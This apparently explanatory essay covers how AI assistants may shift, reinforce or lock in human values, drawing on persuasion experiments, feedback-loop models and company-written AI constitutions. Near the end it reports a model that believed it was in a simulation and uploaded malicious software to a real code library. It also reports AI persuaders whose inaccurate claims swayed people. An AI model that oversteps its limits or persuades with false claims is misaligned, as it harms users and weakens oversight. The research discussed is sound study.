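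Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that *E* might move towards weaker protection of human rights, and that people whose assistants held them to their older values might then be safer. Their measure of how well someone is doing largely reflects how well that person's values fit the surrounding society. By that measure, a white opponent of segregation in Alabama in 1955 would have done badly. The researchers make no ethical claims for the measure and say that resisting society may at times be morally necessary.

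The main result still holds if *E* means only the direction in which people's surroundings are pushing them. On that reading, influence of this kind slows changes in values, good or bad. Whether a slower change is worse depends on the change, and people who disagree about the values will disagree about that too.

The basic model also assumes that the assistant pulls its user towards her own past, because *M* has no source except *V*. A real assistant also reflects what its makers trained it to do, and could pull people towards the views of a company, a government or a political campaign. It could even speed up a change. An assistant that told Saudi husbands how many other men supported women's employment would probably have had the same effect as the researchers who told them.

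The model also gives everybody an assistant with the same settings. Nobody in it is born or dies, so it omits the change in values that ordinarily happens as young people replace old ones. All the results come from algebra and simulation, not from observing users. Tomašev and colleagues present such models as a cheap way to decide which questions deserve more expensive research.

### How far AI systems move people

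No one has measured α for a real assistant, but there is good evidence that AI systems can change people's opinions when they try. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

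The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

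The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI system made to write as briefly and slowly as a debater did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

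Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

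These experiments don't show that AI systems change values. Someone can change her mind about a policy because she has learned a new fact and still care about the same things. The researchers also told the AI systems to persuade, which the woman's care planner was never asked to do. Each experiment tested a single conversation, while the assistant in the DeepMind model has a small influence at every step. Daily conversations might add up to a lasting change, or people might stop paying attention.

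Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others that comes closer to everyday use. People wrote with the help of a language model that leaned towards one side of a policy question, and their own opinions shifted towards that side. The system influenced them while helping with a task, much as the care planner might.

### Opinions that come back as advice

An AI system can also reinforce opinions it learned from its users. Suppose a man half believes that a shrinking population will be good for young people. An AI system that has learned from thousands of users like him tells him this is probably true. He becomes more confident because he takes the answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects his own opinion. The next version of the system then learns from people who are more confident than before.

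Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this loop with a group that is trying to estimate an unknown quantity. There are *N* members, one AI system and *N* − 1 people. Everyone keeps taking honest measurements. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight of *b*. People don't realise that they are counting their own evidence twice. If

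(*N* − 1)*ab* > 1

the group becomes certain of a wrong answer, however many measurements its members take. With 100 people and one AI system, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues add that the condition won't automatically hold for very large groups, because people tend to give less weight to what each member of a large group thinks.

They also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one extreme. Real people may well be harder to sway than a language model told to trust an authority.

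Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied users' messages were on subjects such as morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when OpenAI introduces a version trained on more recent human writing. On their main measure, this happened at all three version changes for which they had data.

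The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after a new version, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. People may also write about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

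The mathematical argument is also limited when applied to values. It shows how a group can become sure of something false, so it assumes there is a true answer that the group could have found. The same loop could make people more certain that daughters should look after their parents, but showing that they were wrong would require a moral argument.

AI systems can also influence one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of language models play a naming game similar to the one Centola and his colleagues used with people. The groups settled on shared names without central direction. Some groups came to favour a particular name even though the models had shown no preference for it individually, and a committed minority could overturn an established name.

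AI assistants may soon settle questions that matter more than a name. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two users who never meet but whose assistants learn from each other. When the assistants adjusted to each other much faster than to their users, they converged, and each stayed some distance from its own user's values. Similarly, if the assistants of a brother and sister negotiated over who should visit their mother, they might settle on a rule that neither sibling would have chosen.

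### Assistants that keep learning

One remedy is for the system to keep updating its picture of people's values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) and concluded that alignment should mean an ongoing process between people and machines. Tzeng and Dignum likewise argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) that a system with a fixed objective may fail when society changes, for example when people start to care more about the environment.

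Constant updating works well in the DeepMind model only because the model treats every change in *V* as the user's own. The assistant moves towards her values regardless of why they changed. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks the woman into opposing public spending on care homes. If she is like the people in the persuasion experiments, most of the effect will fade within months. But an assistant that learns quickly will record her new opinion as one of her values, plan around it and keep reminding her of it as it fades. A slower assistant would hardly have registered the change, but it would also act on outdated values for longer.

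People's behaviour can also mislead an assistant. Tzeng and Dignum imagine an employee who values honesty and whose manager tells her to withhold some information from a client during a negotiation. If she complies, an assistant that learns from her behaviour might conclude that she values honesty less than she did. People often make such compromises and later return to their values, so the assistant would have to learn slowly, from her conduct over a long period. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could also make the system swing back and forth.

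The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. An AI assistant that learns only from her history gives no weight to her future selves. It can't find out what she will value in ten years, but it could ask from time to time whether she still wants things done the same way.

### Constitutions that companies write

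A company can write down how its AI system should behave, rather than have the system infer values from each user, and change the text when it sees a reason to. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has published what it calls a constitution since May 2023. It wrote a new one partly because Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new text explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Someone who knows the reason for a rule can often tell what to do in a case that the rule's authors never considered, and Anthropic hopes the same is true of Claude.

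Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training, calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude", and aims to keep its other guidance consistent with it. The document partly serves the same function as Hart's rule of recognition, because it helps staff decide which of two conflicting instructions should prevail. It applies to Anthropic's main public models but not fully to some models built for specialised uses.

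Anthropic decides what Claude's constitution says. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen reviewers, including a California judge, a Vatican official and Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain noted that Anthropic has been open that this is not a constitution in the legal sense, one "flowing from the governed". Anthropic expects to revise the text and consult more experts, but its users have no vote. An article in Lawfare leaves open whether outsiders who examine the document will ever have meaningful authority to amend it.

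At first, people using Claude had no official way to read the norms it was trained on. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The published version is also hard to read, because Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's objection that Anthropic never explains why it assumes the public won't be interested in the details. He argues that if the company thought the text too difficult for most readers, it should have written another version for them.

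OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and it too decides on the amendments. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked about a thousand people in different countries how its models should answer contested questions, and had changed the Model Spec on some points where the respondents disagreed with it. This gave the public some influence, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

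An earlier experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gave the public a larger role. About a thousand Americans proposed principles for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers trained a model on the result. Tomašev and colleagues report that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. The participants wrote the principles but could not make Anthropic use them in its products.

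After amending a model's constitution, a company has to train the change into the model and then find out whether the training worked, whereas courts must apply a new statute at once. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic told the audience at Harvard that he could not promise Claude would follow everything in its constitution. In one case, the model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulation and uploaded malicious software to a real public library of computer code. The library removed it within an hour. Harvard Gazette says the incident arguably violated one of the constitution's "hard constraints", the rules that Claude is never supposed to break.

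A fixed text may also draw different communities together. Tomašev and colleagues add a developer's fixed values to their model, halfway between those of two communities. Suppose the values that suit the communities best are +1 and −1. If the assistants have an influence of 0.1 and give the developer's values as much weight as the user's, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. This halves the difference between them, even though their members never meet.

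How much a company's rules for its AI system influence users' values depends on what the rules cover. A rule against deceiving users limits how an assistant may talk to people and leaves them free to reach their own conclusions. Taking a position on a contested question does more to favour a particular answer. In September 2026 Microsoft published a code of conduct for its AI systems that rejects the idea of AI welfare or legal personhood, while Anthropic's constitution describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. People who ask the two companies' assistants about this may get different impressions of a question philosophers have not settled.

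### Recording the reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes changing what a system records about people's values. "Full-stack" means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and governments, with what people value. At present, much of the information about what people value is lost between these levels. For example, a user wants to feel close to her friends, but the platform measures how long she scrolls, the company reports its daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

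On this view, a record of preferences leaves out too much. It may show that someone chose A over B, but not whether she did so from conviction, habit, addiction or social pressure. Written principles name values better, but a language model still has to work out what the words mean and how the values are related. An AI moderator may therefore ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur, because the rule against slurs doesn't include its purpose.

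The proposed alternative is a family of methods called thick models of value. These would record values and norms in a structured form, along with the reasons for them and how they relate. For example, the record might show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. If a user asked for help with her health, the assistant might learn that she wanted energy and enjoyment more than the longest possible life. The methods should also represent values that people hold collectively, such as trust within a community, and help people apply old values to new situations.

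Recording people's reasons along with their preferences would be especially useful when values change. A record of preferences alone would show only that a society that gave up slavery had started to rank things differently. If the record includes reasons, people can explain why they regard the change as progress, for instance because slavery denied some human beings a dignity that belongs to everyone. *Full-Stack Alignment* also calls for systems that distinguish changes people would endorse after reflection from those produced by pressure or manipulation.

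The care planner shows how this could work. An assistant that has recorded only that the woman prefers to do the visits herself has no reason to question the arrangement. If it had also recorded that she does them because her brother lives three hours away, it could recognise that this reason no longer applies when he moves back to town, and ask whether she wants to share the visits. It would not have to wait for a change in her behaviour, which its own plans were making less likely.

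But a persuasive system can supply reasons too. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation, and the inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as the accurate ones. Someone who changed her mind this way could give many reasons for the change and sincerely endorse it. An assistant that checked only whether she had reasons would accept the change. It would also have to check whether her reasons were true, and she would need a way to find out if the assistant had judged them wrongly.

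Somebody must also decide what counts as a value. An evening spent scrolling may be an addiction, or it may be how a lonely man keeps in touch with his friends, and sorting such evenings into cravings and values requires a judgment about how people should live. *Full-Stack Alignment* compares its approach to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without determining what they say, but this comparison makes the task look more neutral than it is.

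Recorded reasons won't settle every disagreement either. The two residents could each record good reasons, one about fairness to women and the other about devotion to parents. Their neighbours could then see exactly what the two disagreed about, but the town would still have to choose. The question is mostly hypothetical for now, because *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models of value as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.
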